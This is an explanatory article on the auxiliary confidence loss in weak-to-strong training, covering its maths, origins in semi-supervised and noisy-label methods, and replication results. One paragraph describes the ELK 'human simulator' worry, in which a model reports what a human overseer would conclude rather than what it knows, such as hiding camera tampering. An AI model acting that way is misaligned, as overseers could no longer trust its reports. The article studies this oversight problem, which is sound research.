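# The auxiliary confidence loss in weak-to-strong training, and whether theory explains its effect

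## What is weak-to-strong training, and why might a strong model copy weak errors?

Weak-to-strong training means fine-tuning a large language model on labels from a smaller, less accurate model. The large model has already been pretrained to predict text from a very large collection of writing, and fine-tuning adapts it to one task, such as judging whether an answer to a science question is correct. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) tested this at OpenAI and found that the large model usually becomes more accurate than the small model whose labels it learned from. They also tried adding a term to the training loss, the auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the large model's own predictions even where they conflict with the labels. The added term helped considerably on most of their language tasks. Researchers have since proposed many mathematical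 explanations of why weak-to-strong training works, but it is less clear whether these explanations cover training with the added term.

Developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training strengthens whatever they rate highly. This works as long as the raters can tell good outputs from bad ones. But a model more capable than its raters might write a million lines of code that no person could check for security holes. OpenAI's 2023 announcement of Burns and colleagues' experiment, *Weak-to-strong generalization*, calls people in this position "weak supervisors". To study a version of this problem with the models they had, the researchers put a small model in place of the human rater and a large model in place of the superhuman one.

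### The setup and its score

Burns and colleagues split a dataset with known correct answers in half, keeping related examples, such as two questions about the same passage, in the same half. They fine-tune a small pretrained model, the weak supervisor, on the first half using the correct answers. Its predictions on the second half are the weak labels. They then fine-tune a large pretrained model, the strong student, on the second half using the weak labels. For comparison, they also fine-tune another copy of the large pretrained model on correct answers. Its accuracy is the strong ceiling, an estimate of how well the large model does the task when trained with correct labels.

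Their main tests use 22 language datasets in yes/no form. A multiple-choice science question becomes several examples that each pair the question with one candidate answer, and the model gives a probability that the answer is correct. The classes are balanced, so guessing scores 50%. A weak label is the supervisor's probability, such as 0.9 or 0.55, so it shows how confident the supervisor is as well as which answer it favors. The team ran similar experiments on chess puzzles and on predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) later presented the same three fine-tuning runs as the usual pipeline.

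The student's accuracy alone is hard to interpret. A student at 72% has done well if its ceiling is 74% and poorly if its ceiling is 95%. Burns and colleagues therefore report the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right on 60% of the test examples, the student on 72% and the ceiling model on 90%. The gap between supervisor and ceiling is 30 points and the student has closed 12 of them, so the PGR is 12/30, or 0.4. A student as accurate as its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one as accurate as the ceiling model has a PGR of 1, and one less accurate than its supervisor has a negative PGR.

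When the gap is small, small changes in student accuracy move the PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 80% and a ceiling at 82%, half a percentage point of student accuracy moves it by 0.25, compared with less than 0.02 in the example above. PGR also requires correct answers, both to train the ceiling model and to score all three models. Researchers can therefore compute it only for tasks that people can already check, not for the superhuman tasks that motivate the work.

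Researchers still use the weak-to-strong setup. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, a report from Anthropic, Wen, Qiu and colleagues treat weak-to-strong supervision as an open problem. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached a best PGR of 0.23. A team of AI agents working on the same problem then reached 0.97 in five days. But when the researchers applied one of the agents' better methods to a production model, the improvement was half a point, which is within the noise. A high PGR on one dataset with one pair of models may not be good evidence of how well a method works elsewhere.

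### The training objective

Training adjusts a model so as to lower a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions lie from its targets. Under plain imitation the only targets are the weak labels, and no part of the loss refers to what the student itself would have predicted. The usual loss for a yes/no task is cross-entropy. Write w for the weak label, the supervisor's probability of "yes", and p for the student's probability of "yes". Then

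CE(w, p) = −w log p − (1 − w) log(1 − p)

The penalty if the answer is "yes" is −log p, which is close to zero when p is close to 1 and grows without limit as p approaches 0. The matching penalty for "no" is −log(1 − p). Cross-entropy averages the two penalties, weighting them by the probabilities in the label.

A related quantity, entropy, measures how undecided a single probability is:

H(w) = −w log w − (1 − w) log(1 − w)

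With natural logarithms, the label's entropy peaks at about 0.69 when w = 0.5 and falls to zero when w is 0 or 1. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) uses the standard identity that cross-entropy equals the entropy of the label plus the Kullback–Leibler divergence between label and prediction. This divergence measures mismatch. It is never negative, and it is zero only when p = w. Training cannot change the entropy of a fixed label, so the loss reaches its minimum only when p equals w, which means the prediction also reproduces the supervisor's doubt.

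Suppose the correct answer to a question is "yes", but the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of only 0.3, so its label is wrong. If p is the probability the student gives "yes", the student's loss is 0.61 when it copies the label (p = 0.3), 0.69 when it is undecided (p = 0.5), and 1.64 when it is confident and right (p = 0.9). Training on this example therefore pushes the student away from the correct answer, and pushes harder the more confident the student is in that answer.

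### Where the gain comes from

A student that gave the supervisor's answer on every new example would have the supervisor's accuracy and a PGR of zero. It can outperform the supervisor only by disagreeing with it on some examples.

In a yes/no task, any answer that differs from a wrong answer is right. Suppose the supervisor gets 60 of 100 test questions right and the student gets 72. The student must have disagreed with the supervisor on at least 12 of the 40 questions the supervisor got wrong. If the student also got 5 of the supervisor's 60 correct answers wrong, it must have corrected 17 errors. Disagreement improves accuracy only if it falls mostly on the supervisor's errors, and the loss doesn't identify which labels are wrong.

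Burns and colleagues write that, with unlimited training data, fitting the weak labels should lead to perfect imitation of the weak model. Their actual runs are much shorter. On the language tasks, the student passes over its half of the data twice, and they stop training early based on how well the student matches held-out weak labels. The student may therefore not imitate the weak model perfectly, but this doesn't explain why departing from the weak labels should make it more accurate.

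One suggestion is that the two models are good at different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a student with 60% accuracy that trains on the labels of a 70% supervisor and ends at 75%, and examines this gain in terms of complementary knowledge. If the models get different questions right, the student can learn from the labels what the supervisor has learned from the task while keeping some of what it already knew. This shows why a score above both starting points is possible, but not why a loss that favours agreement with the labels would preserve the student's better answers. The paper's experiments also train the student with the confidence-based objective of Burns and colleagues, so they do not test plain imitation.

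Burns and colleagues describe the aim as learning the supervisor's intent without its mistakes, where "intent" means the task its labels are supposed to convey. The student could learn to say "yes" when the answer is correct, which matches the labels wherever the supervisor is right. It could instead learn to say "yes" whenever the supervisor would, which matches all the labels. A sufficiently flexible student with enough data will end up with the second rule because its loss is lower. Pretraining might prevent this. A large model may already represent whether an answer is correct, so a limited number of flawed labels could be enough to bring that out before the student learns the supervisor's peculiarities.

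The concern that a strong model might copy its supervisor's errors predates the experiment. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a model that predicts what a security camera will show. The model has information that someone tampered with the camera, but a person watching the picture can't see this. If developers train the model on that person's judgements, it may learn to report what the person would conclude from the picture. Burns and colleagues call this failure a "human simulator", and their experimental version of it is a student that reproduces a small model's errors.

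The kind of errors in the labels strongly affects which rule a student learns, as several side experiments by Burns and colleagues show. In one, they trained simple linear classifiers on the internal features that a mid-sized model computes for a set of science questions. Each weak supervisor had access to only some of the features, while the student had access to all of them and so could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The student improved very little on its supervisors, and it agreed with the weak labels considerably more often than those labels were right. The researchers then made a second set of labels with the same accuracy by taking the correct labels and flipping some of them at random. Students trained on this second set were much more accurate than the labels.

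Random errors are harmless because the student cannot predict them from the questions. If 30% of the labels are flipped at random, the labels for questions whose true answer is "yes" average 0.7. The best-fitting prediction for these questions is therefore 0.7, which is above one half and so still gives the correct answer. Systematic errors are different because the student can learn to predict them from the questions. When Burns and colleagues flipped the labels of the longest examples, students overfitted to the errors much faster than they did with labels from a real weak model, where they often improved first.

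They also tested an extreme case by adding a sentence to every prompt that stated the weak model's answer, so the student could copy it directly. Under plain imitation, the average PGR fell to 0.002, compared with about 0.2 on the unaltered tasks. The students, supervisors and loss were the same in both cases, but the altered prompts made the weak model's errors easier to imitate.

Burns and colleagues acknowledge two differences between their experiments and the situation they are meant to model, in which humans supervise superhuman models. First, future models that learn from vast amounts of human writing may reproduce human errors much more readily than the strong models in these experiments reproduce a small model's errors, so the experiments may understate the problem of copying. Second, pretraining text contains human answers to many of the test tasks, at least indirectly, which may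 make the large model's ability easier to draw out than superhuman knowledge that nobody wrote down.

Theories of weak-to-strong gains try to explain what stops the student from fully matching the weak labels it is trained on, and why that helps. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) groups a number of them by the advantage they give the student. In some, the student can represent more than its supervisor can. In others, it trains under heavier or different regularization (constraints that keep it from fitting its data exactly), or it stops training early, before it has absorbed all the errors. In Mulgund and Pabbaraju's geometric picture, the student moves as close to the weak labels as its own representation allows, and the remaining distance measures its gain.

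The auxiliary confidence loss replaces the weak label as the training target with a mixture of that label and the student's own current predictions. Because this loss can favour disagreeing with a weak label, the student may do so even if it has the capacity to copy the label and training isn't stopped early. It is therefore unclear whether theories based on the original objective still apply.

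## How does the auxiliary confidence loss work?

Burns and colleagues build the loss from two cross-entropies. One compares the student's probability of "yes", p, with the weak label w, exactly as in plain imitation. The other compares p with h, the student's hardened prediction, which is 1 when p lies above a cut-off and 0 when it doesn't. The self-label weight α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the balance between them:

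L = (1 − α) · CE(w, p) + α · CE(h, p)

The student trains only on the weak labels when α = 0 and only on its own answers when α = 1.

The two terms amount to a single cross-entropy with an altered label, as Burns and colleagues point out. Cross-entropy multiplies the penalty −log p by the label. In the formula above that penalty appears once with weight (1 − α)w and once with weight αh, so its total weight is (1 − α)w + αh. The other penalty, −log(1 − p), gets the rest, because the weights sum to one. Therefore

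L = CE((1 − α)w + αh, p)

The mixed target is (1 − α)w + αh. Suppose the weak label is w = 0.3 and α = 0.5. If the student currently answers "yes", then h = 1 and the target is 0.65. If it answers "no", then h = 0 and the target is 0.15. The target for the same weak label therefore changes whenever the student's answer does.

Burns and colleagues start training with α at 0, raise it linearly over the first 20% of training, and then hold it at 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. The students go through their data twice, so this warm-up ends 40% of the way through the first pass. The student is updated after each batch of 32 examples, and Burns and colleagues reset the cut-off for every batch so that exactly half of its examples lie above it.

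### How the loss moves a prediction

Training changes p by way of the logit z, the student's raw score before conversion to a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Write q for the mixed target. The slope of the cross-entropy with respect to p is (p − q) / (p(1 − p)), and the slope of p with respect to z is p(1 − p). Multiplying them gives the slope of the loss with respect to the logit:

dL/dz = p − q = p − [(1 − α)w + αh]

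Each update moves the logit against the slope, which is positive when p is above the target and negative when it is below, so training moves p toward the target. The formula treats h as a constant, which is correct except at the cut-off, because a small change in p anywhere else does not change h.

In the earlier example, the correct answer is "yes" but the weak label is only 0.3. If the student starts at p = 0.8, which is above the cut-off, then h = 1.

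| α | Mixed target | Slope at p = 0.8 | Where p settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain imitation) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | −0.025 | 0.825 |

Plain imitation pulls the student down to 0.3, so it gives the wrong answer. With α = 0.5, the downward pull is less than a third as strong and stops at 0.65, where the student still answers "yes". At this setting, the added term keeps the weak label from changing the student's answer but doesn't make the student more confident in it. The two pulls cancel at an α of about 0.71, and with α = 0.75 the student ends up slightly more confident than it began.

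The calculation doesn't use the correct answer. If the supervisor were right and the student wrong, the same arithmetic could preserve the student's mistake. With w = 0.7, p = 0.2 and α = 0.5, the target is 0.35, so the student keeps answering "no" to a question whose answer is "yes".

Hardening the student's prediction also matters. If the mixed target contained the student's own probability, held fixed, instead of h, the slope of the second term would be p − p, which is zero. The term would then only reduce the weight on the weak labels, and the student would still drift towards w, but more slowly. Rounding p to 1 or 0 separates the target from the prediction, so the second term pushes the prediction towards h.

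### Which answers can last

The table applies only if h stays at 1, which requires the student to settle on the same side of the cut-off as it started. The analysis below applies Burns and colleagues' formula to a single example in isolation, with α held constant and the cut-off fixed at 0.5. They did not do this analysis themselves.

A student that answers "yes" has h = 1 and moves towards (1 − α)w + α. It will go on answering "yes" if that target is above 0.5, which happens when w > (0.5 − α)/(1 − α). A student that answers "no" has h = 0 and moves towards (1 − α)w. It will go on answering "no" if that is below 0.5, which happens when w < 0.5/(1 − α). Both answers sustain themselves when w lies between these limits:

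(0.5 − α)/(1 − α) < w < 0.5/(1 − α)

At α = 0, the weak label w alone decides which answer the target favors, with the threshold at 0.5. At α = 0.3, the student's own answer decides when w is between 0.286 and 0.714, so a weak label of 0.3 can't overturn a "yes", but a label of 0.2 can. Once α reaches 0.5, the student's answer decides for every w strictly between 0 and 1. At α = 0.75, it also decides at the endpoints. If the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of zero, a student that answers "yes" still has a target of 0.75.

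Once α reaches either of the maximum values that Burns and colleagues use, a weak label can therefore no longer change the student's answer on an isolated example. The label still affects the student's confidence. With α = 0.5, a student that answers "yes" settles at 0.65 if w = 0.3 and at 0.95 if w = 0.9.

The two outcomes have different losses. For w = 0.3 and α = 0.5, the loss has one low point at p = 0.15, where it is about 0.42, and another at p = 0.65, where it is about 0.65. Between them, at p = 0.5, it rises to 0.69. For any α below 1, the lowest point is the one that agrees with the weak label. When w is below 0.5, for example, the target for "no" is further from 0.5 than the target for "yes", so it has lower entropy. The student keeps disagreeing because training reduces the loss in small steps and doesn't pass through the higher losses between the two low points. If we looked only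 for the prediction with the lowest loss, we would conclude, for this example, that the student ends up agreeing with its supervisor.

If weak labels can't change the answer once α is high, they must have most of their effect in other ways, one of which is through the warm-up. Training begins as plain imitation, and while α is small the weak labels pull every prediction towards their own side. A weak label of w = 0.3 can no longer pull a student's correct "yes" below 0.5 once α passes 0.286. With a maximum α of 0.5, that happens about 11% of the way through training, and with a maximum of 0.75, at about 8%. The outcome depends on whether the student's prediction is still above 0.5 at that point. If it has already fallen below, h becomes 0 and the confidence term reinforces the supervisor's error.

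The student also learns what the task is during the early phase. Burns and colleagues replace the part of the model that predicts the next word with a small classifier, which starts from the model's existing weights for the words "0" and "1". Its first answers may reflect some relevant knowledge, but the model has not yet been trained to use "1" to mean a correct answer to a science question. A large α from the first step would strengthen these early answers before training on the weak labels had corrected them.

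Weak labels also act through the parameters that all examples share. An update on one question changes the student's answers to similar questions. Suppose the student treats ten questions alike and gives all of them the same p. The average slope for the group is then

p − [(1 − α)w̄ + αh]

where w̄ is the average weak label. If the correct answer to all ten is "yes", and the supervisor gives 0.8 on seven of them and 0.3 on the other three, the average is 0.65. The group moves towards "yes" from the start, the hardened prediction becomes 1, and the seven good labels correct the three bad ones. With α = 0.5 the student settles at 0.825 on all ten.

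If the errors are systematic, with seven labels at 0.2 and three at 0.7, the average label is 0.35. A student that starts undecided will move towards "no", and the added term will then push its probability down to 0.175 instead of 0.35. A student that starts out confident of "yes" may stay above 0.5 until α reaches about 0.23, which is large enough to keep it there. So the confidence loss can preserve knowledge that the student brings from pretraining, but where the student has none, it reinforces the supervisor's consistent errors.

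A calculation on one example, or on a group of identical examples, leaves out much of what happens in practice. An update on one real question may shift the student's prediction on a dissimilar one in either direction. Updates are also large enough that a prediction can cross the cut-off by accident. Early stopping on held-out weak labels favours versions of the student that agree with its supervisor. Accuracy is measured on test questions, which have neither kind of training target. The analysis shows that the loss permits lasting disagreement, but not how often the student is correct when it disagrees.

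### The cut-off within a batch

Burns and colleagues set the cut-off so that half of each batch hardens to 1, rather than fixing it at 0.5. Suppose the student gives "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.65, 0.6, 0.55, 0.4 and 0.2 on a batch of eight examples. Six of these are above 0.5, but only the top four harden to 1, so the cut-off falls between 0.65 and 0.6. The examples at 0.6 and 0.55 therefore harden to 0, although the student gives "yes" the higher probability for both.

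The batch cut-off can reverse the direction of training. Suppose the example at 0.6 has a weak label of 0.7, so that the student and the supervisor both favour "yes". With α = 0.5 and a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the target would be 0.85 and p would rise. With the batch cut-off, the target is 0.35 and p falls, only because four other examples in the batch have higher scores. In another batch, the same example might harden to 1. The hardened prediction depends on how the student ranks an example against the rest of its batch, so an answer sustains itself only for examples that usually rank well above or below the middle.

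The batch cut-off prevents the student from collapsing into one answer by pushing its predictions on half of the examples in each batch towards 0. With a fixed cut-off and α above 0.5, a student that answered "yes" to everything would have a target above 0.5 on every example, whatever the labels, so nothing would pull it away from that answer.

The rule assumes that about half of the correct answers are "yes", which Burns and colleagues know because they balanced the datasets themselves. They call this assumption a prior over the distribution of labels. For unbalanced data, or for more than two classes, they recommend estimating each class's share from the weak model's predictions. They report that the balancing made little difference for most datasets and pairs of models, though it helped significantly in a few.

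Even on balanced data, the assumption is only roughly true of any one batch. In a random batch of 32 examples from a balanced dataset, the number with the answer "yes" differs from 16 by about 2.2 on average. A student that ranked every example perfectly would therefore still get about 7% of its hardened predictions wrong. These errors fall on the examples closest to the cut-off, and they should partly cancel out over training because batches vary.

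The rule becomes impractical with many classes, as Burns and colleagues acknowledge. A batch of 32 can hold 16 examples of each of two classes, but if there were a thousand classes, most would not appear in it. Text generation is harder still, because the model chooses from many thousands of words and word fragments at each step.

The paper also mentions a possible alternative for generation, a loss that makes no comparison across the batch. It multiplies the weak and strong models' probabilities for each class and rescales the products so that they sum to one. If the weak model gives a class probability w = 0.3 and the strong model gives it p = 0.8, the target is 0.24/(0.24 + 0.14), or 0.63, which is close to the mixed target at α = 0.5. But the two losses behave quite differently on an isolated example. With the product, the target is below p whenever w is below 0.5, so the strong model's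 probability keeps falling until it agrees with the weak model, and then the strong model becomes more certain than the weak model was. In early trials this loss beat plain imitation on two tasks but fell well short of the main confidence loss. That result is consistent with the calculation but hardly proves that this is the reason.

### The released code and later versions

Burns and colleagues also published code for the experiments, with a warning that it doesn't use exactly the paper's settings. It computes the same mixed target, and it explicitly blocks training from changing the student through h. The other settings differ:

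| Setting | Paper | Released code |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum α | 0.75 for the largest students, 0.5 for others | 0.5 by default for all sizes |
| Warm-up | Straight rise over the first 20% of training | Rises to 0.05 over the first 10%, then jumps to 0.5 |
| Share of a batch hardened to "yes" | Half | The average weak label in that batch |

The weight jumps because, during the warm-up, the code multiplies the maximum weight by the fraction of all training completed. That fraction is only 0.1 when the warm-up ends and the code switches to the full weight. Training is therefore close to plain imitation of the supervisor for the first tenth, then almost immediately starts to reinforce the student's own answers. In the paper's version the change is gradual, and the student can keep its disagreements with a hesitant supervisor earlier than those with a confident one.

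The weak labels also affect the target through the different cut-off. If the supervisor's probabilities of "yes" average 0.6 over a batch, about 60% of the student's predictions harden to 1. This works on unbalanced data without knowing the correct answers, but a supervisor whose probabilities of "yes" are too high on average will pass on that bias. The code also sets all the weights of the student's classifier to zero at the start, so every first prediction is exactly 0.5. Hardening these predictions would be meaningless, and the warm-up gives them no weight on the first step.

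EleutherAI uses the same mixed target with α = 0.5, but processes one example at a time and sets the cut-off at the median of the student's last 32 predictions. *Bayesian WeakS-to-Strong from Text Classification to Generation* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) takes whichever class the student currently gives the highest probability. With two classes, this is a fixed cut-off of 0.5, the case for which the limits on w above were derived, and it has no protection against collapse into one answer. Different groups' results for "the confidence loss" may therefore come from rather different procedures.

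### Where the loss comes from

The ideas behind the auxiliary confidence loss predate weak-to-strong training. In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio's *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization* described a way to train a model when only some of the data has labels. The method fits the labelled examples in the usual way and adds a penalty on the unlabelled ones, equal to a weight λ times the entropy of the model's prediction. This penalty favours confident predictions. If the classes are well separated, few examples should be ambiguous, so a model with uncertain predictions on many examples probably has its decision boundary in the wrong place.

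Grandvalet and Bengio also suggested increasing λ slowly, so that training would be less likely to get stuck in a poor solution. The warm-up of α has much the same purpose. Grandvalet and Bengio then tested the penalty on data that violated the assumption about separate classes, using two clusters of points with the true boundary running through the middle of each. The penalty did no harm, but only because they chose λ by checking against correct labels, which led them to set it close to zero. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no correct labels to use in choosing α.

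EleutherAI notes that the confidence term becomes an entropy penalty if the student's probability p replaces the hardened label h and gradients flow through both copies of p. When p is barely above 0.5, the entropy's slope with respect to the student's logit is close to zero, while the hardened term's slope is close to −0.5. The hardened term therefore pushes hardest on the examples the student is least sure about.

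The hardening comes from Lee's *Pseudo-Label* (2013), which was also designed for unlabelled data. At each update, the method treats the class with the highest score as the true label and trains on it. The paper links this to entropy minimization and to the same preference for boundaries that run through sparse regions of the data.

Both of these methods use the model's own predictions in place of missing labels. *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (Reed, Lee and colleagues, 2014) uses them to adjust existing labels that may be wrong. Its hard version trains on a mixture of the given label and the model's current top class, which is the formula above with a weight of β on the label in place of 1 − α. The paper also gives a yes/no version with a cut-off of 0.5, for detecting objects in images. Burns and colleagues instead take the labels from a weaker model,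 as probabilities, and add the batch cut-off and the schedule for α.

Reed and colleagues give an example of why training a network partly on its own predictions might help when labels are wrong. Suppose two similar objects appear in the training images but annotators marked only one of them. To fit the labels, the network has to learn some difference between the two, although a good detector should treat them alike. If the training target partly includes the network's own prediction, the penalty for recognizing both is smaller. As the network improves, its predictions become more reliable, and bad labels are easier to identify because they conflict with its predictions on similar examples. Reed and colleagues warn, however, that a model that discounts its labels too much could become a "delusional agent".

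α controls how much the model can discount its labels. With labels of exactly 0 or 1, an isolated disagreement can last only if α exceeds 0.5. Below that, the model's own prediction reduces the penalty for disagreeing, but training eventually moves the prediction to the label. Reed and colleagues also tried a soft version, which leaves the model's probabilities unrounded, with a weight of only 0.05 on those probabilities, according to *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* (2019). Burns and colleagues use a much higher weight, 0.75, for their largest students. A weight that high makes more sense for a student that has learned a great deal from pretraining than for one that knows the task mainly from its labels.

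A single α for every example also discounts good labels as heavily as bad ones. *L2B* (2022) argues that the fixed weight in Reed and colleagues' method doesn't stop the model from fitting wrong labels and can produce poor corrections. *Unsupervised Label Noise Modeling and Loss Correction* instead estimates, after each pass over the data, how likely each label is to be wrong, and gives the model's own prediction that much weight. The estimate relies on wrong labels having a higher loss than right ones. That is plausible for random errors, but a student that has learned its supervisor's systematic errors will have a low loss on them too, so this refinement may not work in weak-to-strong training.

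## How much does the loss help, and on which tasks and model sizes?

The largest reported effect comes from the original 2023 experiments by Burns and colleagues. They used base models (pretrained but not yet turned into chatbots) that shared GPT-4's general architecture and pretraining data. The largest was GPT-4 itself, with ten million times the pretraining compute of the smallest. When the smallest model labelled the data for the largest, the median PGR over the 22 language datasets was about 0.25 under plain imitation and nearly 0.8 with the confidence loss. In the paper's terms, GPT-4 with a "GPT-2-level" supervisor (a small model from the same series, not GPT-2 itself) came close to GPT-3.5-level performance.

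### How solid is the 2023 result?

Results varied widely around the median. On many of the datasets, the student recovered nearly the whole gap, even with the smallest supervisors. On others, the loss made little difference or lowered accuracy. Burns and colleagues mention that this happened when supervisor and student were close in size, and when larger models did worse on the dataset even after training on correct answers. For the smaller students, the loss was slightly worse than plain imitation overall. The paper lists the 22 datasets by name, but for confidentiality its charts label them only with shuffled numbers, so a reader can't tell which kinds of question benefited.

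It is also hard to say what caused the jump to nearly 0.8. The widest gaps in the experiment necessarily involve the largest students, which also tend to know the most. Those students also trained with a higher maximum α, 0.75 instead of 0.5. The size of the gap, the students' existing knowledge, and the heavier weight on their own answers could each have contributed. Separating these effects would require at least running the largest students with both values of α.

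The size of the improvement also depends on the baseline. In the paper's section on the loss, plain imitation of the smallest supervisor recovers about 25% of the gap, and the loss adds about 55 percentage points. In the introduction, GPT-4 typically recovers about half of the gap by imitating a GPT-2-level model and nearly 80% with the confidence loss, a gain of about 30 points. The two passages may refer to different supervisors. Either gain would be large, but the first is the best case rather than the typical one.

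Overfitting to the development runs is not a very plausible explanation for the confidence loss's largest gains. Burns and colleagues did try more than ten other methods, including stronger weight decay, dropout, averaging the student's weights over training, and a loss designed to withstand noisy labels. Most of these gave no improvement in early trials. The team also checked students against the correct answers many times during development. With so many tests, one method could have looked good by luck. But they tuned their methods only on smaller models and 8 of the 22 datasets, keeping GPT-4 and the other datasets aside, and the largest gains appeared with the largest students.

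The researchers also tried putting five examples with weak labels into the student's prompt instead of fine-tuning it. On average over seven of the language tasks, prompting worked poorly for small students but matched or beat plain imitation for the largest. Fine-tuning with the confidence loss generally did better than either. So the loss does more than make up for a weakness of fine-tuning that a good prompt would avoid.

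The researchers also tried two simpler ways of rewarding confidence. One penalized predictions near 0.5 according to their squared distance from it, and the other penalized entropy. Both helped in early trials that trained only a linear classifier on the student's frozen internal features, but they generally did less well than the main loss when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model. The penalties gave negative results when one class was much more common than the other, or when the researchers left out their balancing procedure. This limits their use on safety problems, where the behaviour a supervisor wants to detect is often rare. The main result comes entirely from data with roughly equal classes, so it provides little evidence about such cases.

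### Chess and reward modelling

The confidence loss was the best method only on the language tasks. In the chess task, the model is given the moves of a game up to a position and has to write the best next move. Plain imitation recovered almost none of the performance gap with the smallest supervisors, though PGR could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size. The best method for chess was bootstrapping, in which a small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which then labels data for the next. Burns and colleagues put two intermediate models between the weak supervisor and the final student. Bootstrapping gave only small improvements on the language tasks.

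The third setting was reward modelling, the task of predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred. Plain imitation usually recovered only about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth. The best method was to train the student first to predict the text of the conversations and replies, without seeing which reply people preferred, and then to fine-tune it on the weak labels. This added roughly 0.1 to 0.2 to the PGR, measured against a ceiling model that had the same extra training. Bootstrapping did not improve results on this task.

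Burns and colleagues acknowledge that none of their methods works in every setting, and they present the methods as proofs of concept. They were furthest from recovering the full performance gap in reward modelling, the setting closest to how developers train chatbots.

### EleutherAI's replication

The research group EleutherAI repeated the experiment with Qwen1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, as the weak supervisor and Llama 3 8B, which has eight billion, as the strong student. The researchers used the datasets from the 2023 paper, including one in two versions, and added two more, for a total of 25. All the models scored almost perfectly on four of these, which left 21 that could show a difference.

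Unlike the original study, EleutherAI fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the model's original weights unchanged. Training lasted up to three passes over the data instead of two. EleutherAI also computed PGR from ROC AUC instead of accuracy. ROC AUC is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen "yes" example above a randomly chosen "no" example. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so it stays the same if the loss makes a student more confident without changing how it ranks the examples. Shifting all the predictions up or down together can change accuracy, because some of them cross 0.5, without changing AUC. The PGR values from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

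Students trained with the confidence loss outperformed their supervisor on all 21 datasets, and outperformed students trained by plain imitation on 16. EleutherAI ran two one-sided significance tests on the difference between the two kinds of student. A paired t-test, which uses the average difference, gave p = .135, and a Wilcoxon test, which ranks the differences by size, gave p = .079. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this favourable if the loss had no effect. Neither is below the usual threshold of .05, and EleutherAI calls the evidence for a positive effect weak.

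The loss helped on 16 of the 21 datasets. If it were equally likely to help or hurt on each one, the chance of at least 16 wins would be about 1.3%. The two tests that EleutherAI ran are less favourable because they also account for how much the loss helped or hurt. With 16 wins, a Wilcoxon p-value of .079 is possible only if the five drops were larger, on average, than the gains. The 1.3% figure also assumes that the datasets are independent, but two of them are versions of the same science questions. The loss seems to have often helped a little at this scale and occasionally hurt by more.

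EleutherAI didn't expect a large effect from these models. To locate them on the chart from the 2023 paper, the researchers needed to convert parameters into pretraining compute. Compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. If developers increase the text in proportion to the parameters, compute grows with the square of the parameter count:

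compute ∝ parameters × tokens ∝ parameters²

Llama 3 8B has 16 times as many parameters as Qwen1.5 0.5B, so by this rule it has 256 times the compute. That is between two and three orders of magnitude, compared with up to seven in the 2023 experiments. The student is also small in absolute terms. If GPT-4 has about two trillion parameters, as EleutherAI assumed, it is 250 times as large as Llama 3 8B, and the student's compute is about 1/60,000 of GPT-4's. In that region of the 2023 chart, the results with and without the confidence loss are close.

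These estimates are rough, because the size of GPT-4 is an assumption and developers can train a small model on far more text than the rule implies. But they would have to be wrong by a very large factor for this pair to come near the conditions of the headline result. EleutherAI's finding is roughly what we would expect from the 2023 chart, and it does not test the large effect.

EleutherAI also tried two modified losses. One replaces the hardened term with an entropy penalty. The other, a "confidence window", uses ordinary cross-entropy with the weak labels but skips any example on which the student's confidence (how far its prediction is from 0.5) exceeds the median confidence of the weak labels. This keeps weak labels from overturning the student's confident answers, but unlike the auxiliary loss it never pushes the student further towards its own answer. Neither modified loss was convincingly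 better than plain imitation. Only the original loss showed possible signs of a consistent improvement.

The group looked for other ways to make the student rely more on its prior knowledge. In one experiment, a trained student relabelled the training data and a fresh copy of the model was trained on the new labels. Two rounds of this produced no consistent gain. In other experiments, the researchers trained simple classifiers on activations from the middle of Llama 3. They used these classifiers to answer the test questions directly, to discard the weak labels that differed most from the classifiers' predictions, or to replace the weak labels altogether. These approaches did worse than ordinary weak-to-strong training, although the classifiers occasionally beat the student on a particular dataset.

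EleutherAI suggests that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already draw out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, which would leave little for the confidence loss to recover. It adds that its negative results may not hold for larger models. It also notes that results varied so much between datasets that anyone using these methods would need some reliable labels to check whether the student had learned the intended task.

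### Later measurements

Other researchers have mostly used the loss as a baseline for their own methods. In 2024, Cui and colleagues tested it on SciQ, a set of science exam questions that is also one of the 22 original datasets. They trained Qwen-7B with five supervisors, each with 0.8 to 1.4 billion parameters, and repeated every run with three random seeds. The loss raised the mean PGR for all five supervisors, by 0.04 to 0.17. The smallest gain is comparable to the variation between seeds, but the others exceed it.

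This is a little surprising if the loss needs a wide gap to work. By EleutherAI's rule, Qwen-7B had only about 30 to 90 times the compute of these supervisors, a narrower gap than where EleutherAI found a weak effect. The rule is even less exact here because the supervisors came from different developers and were trained on different text. Still, the result suggests that the dataset can matter as much as the difference in size.

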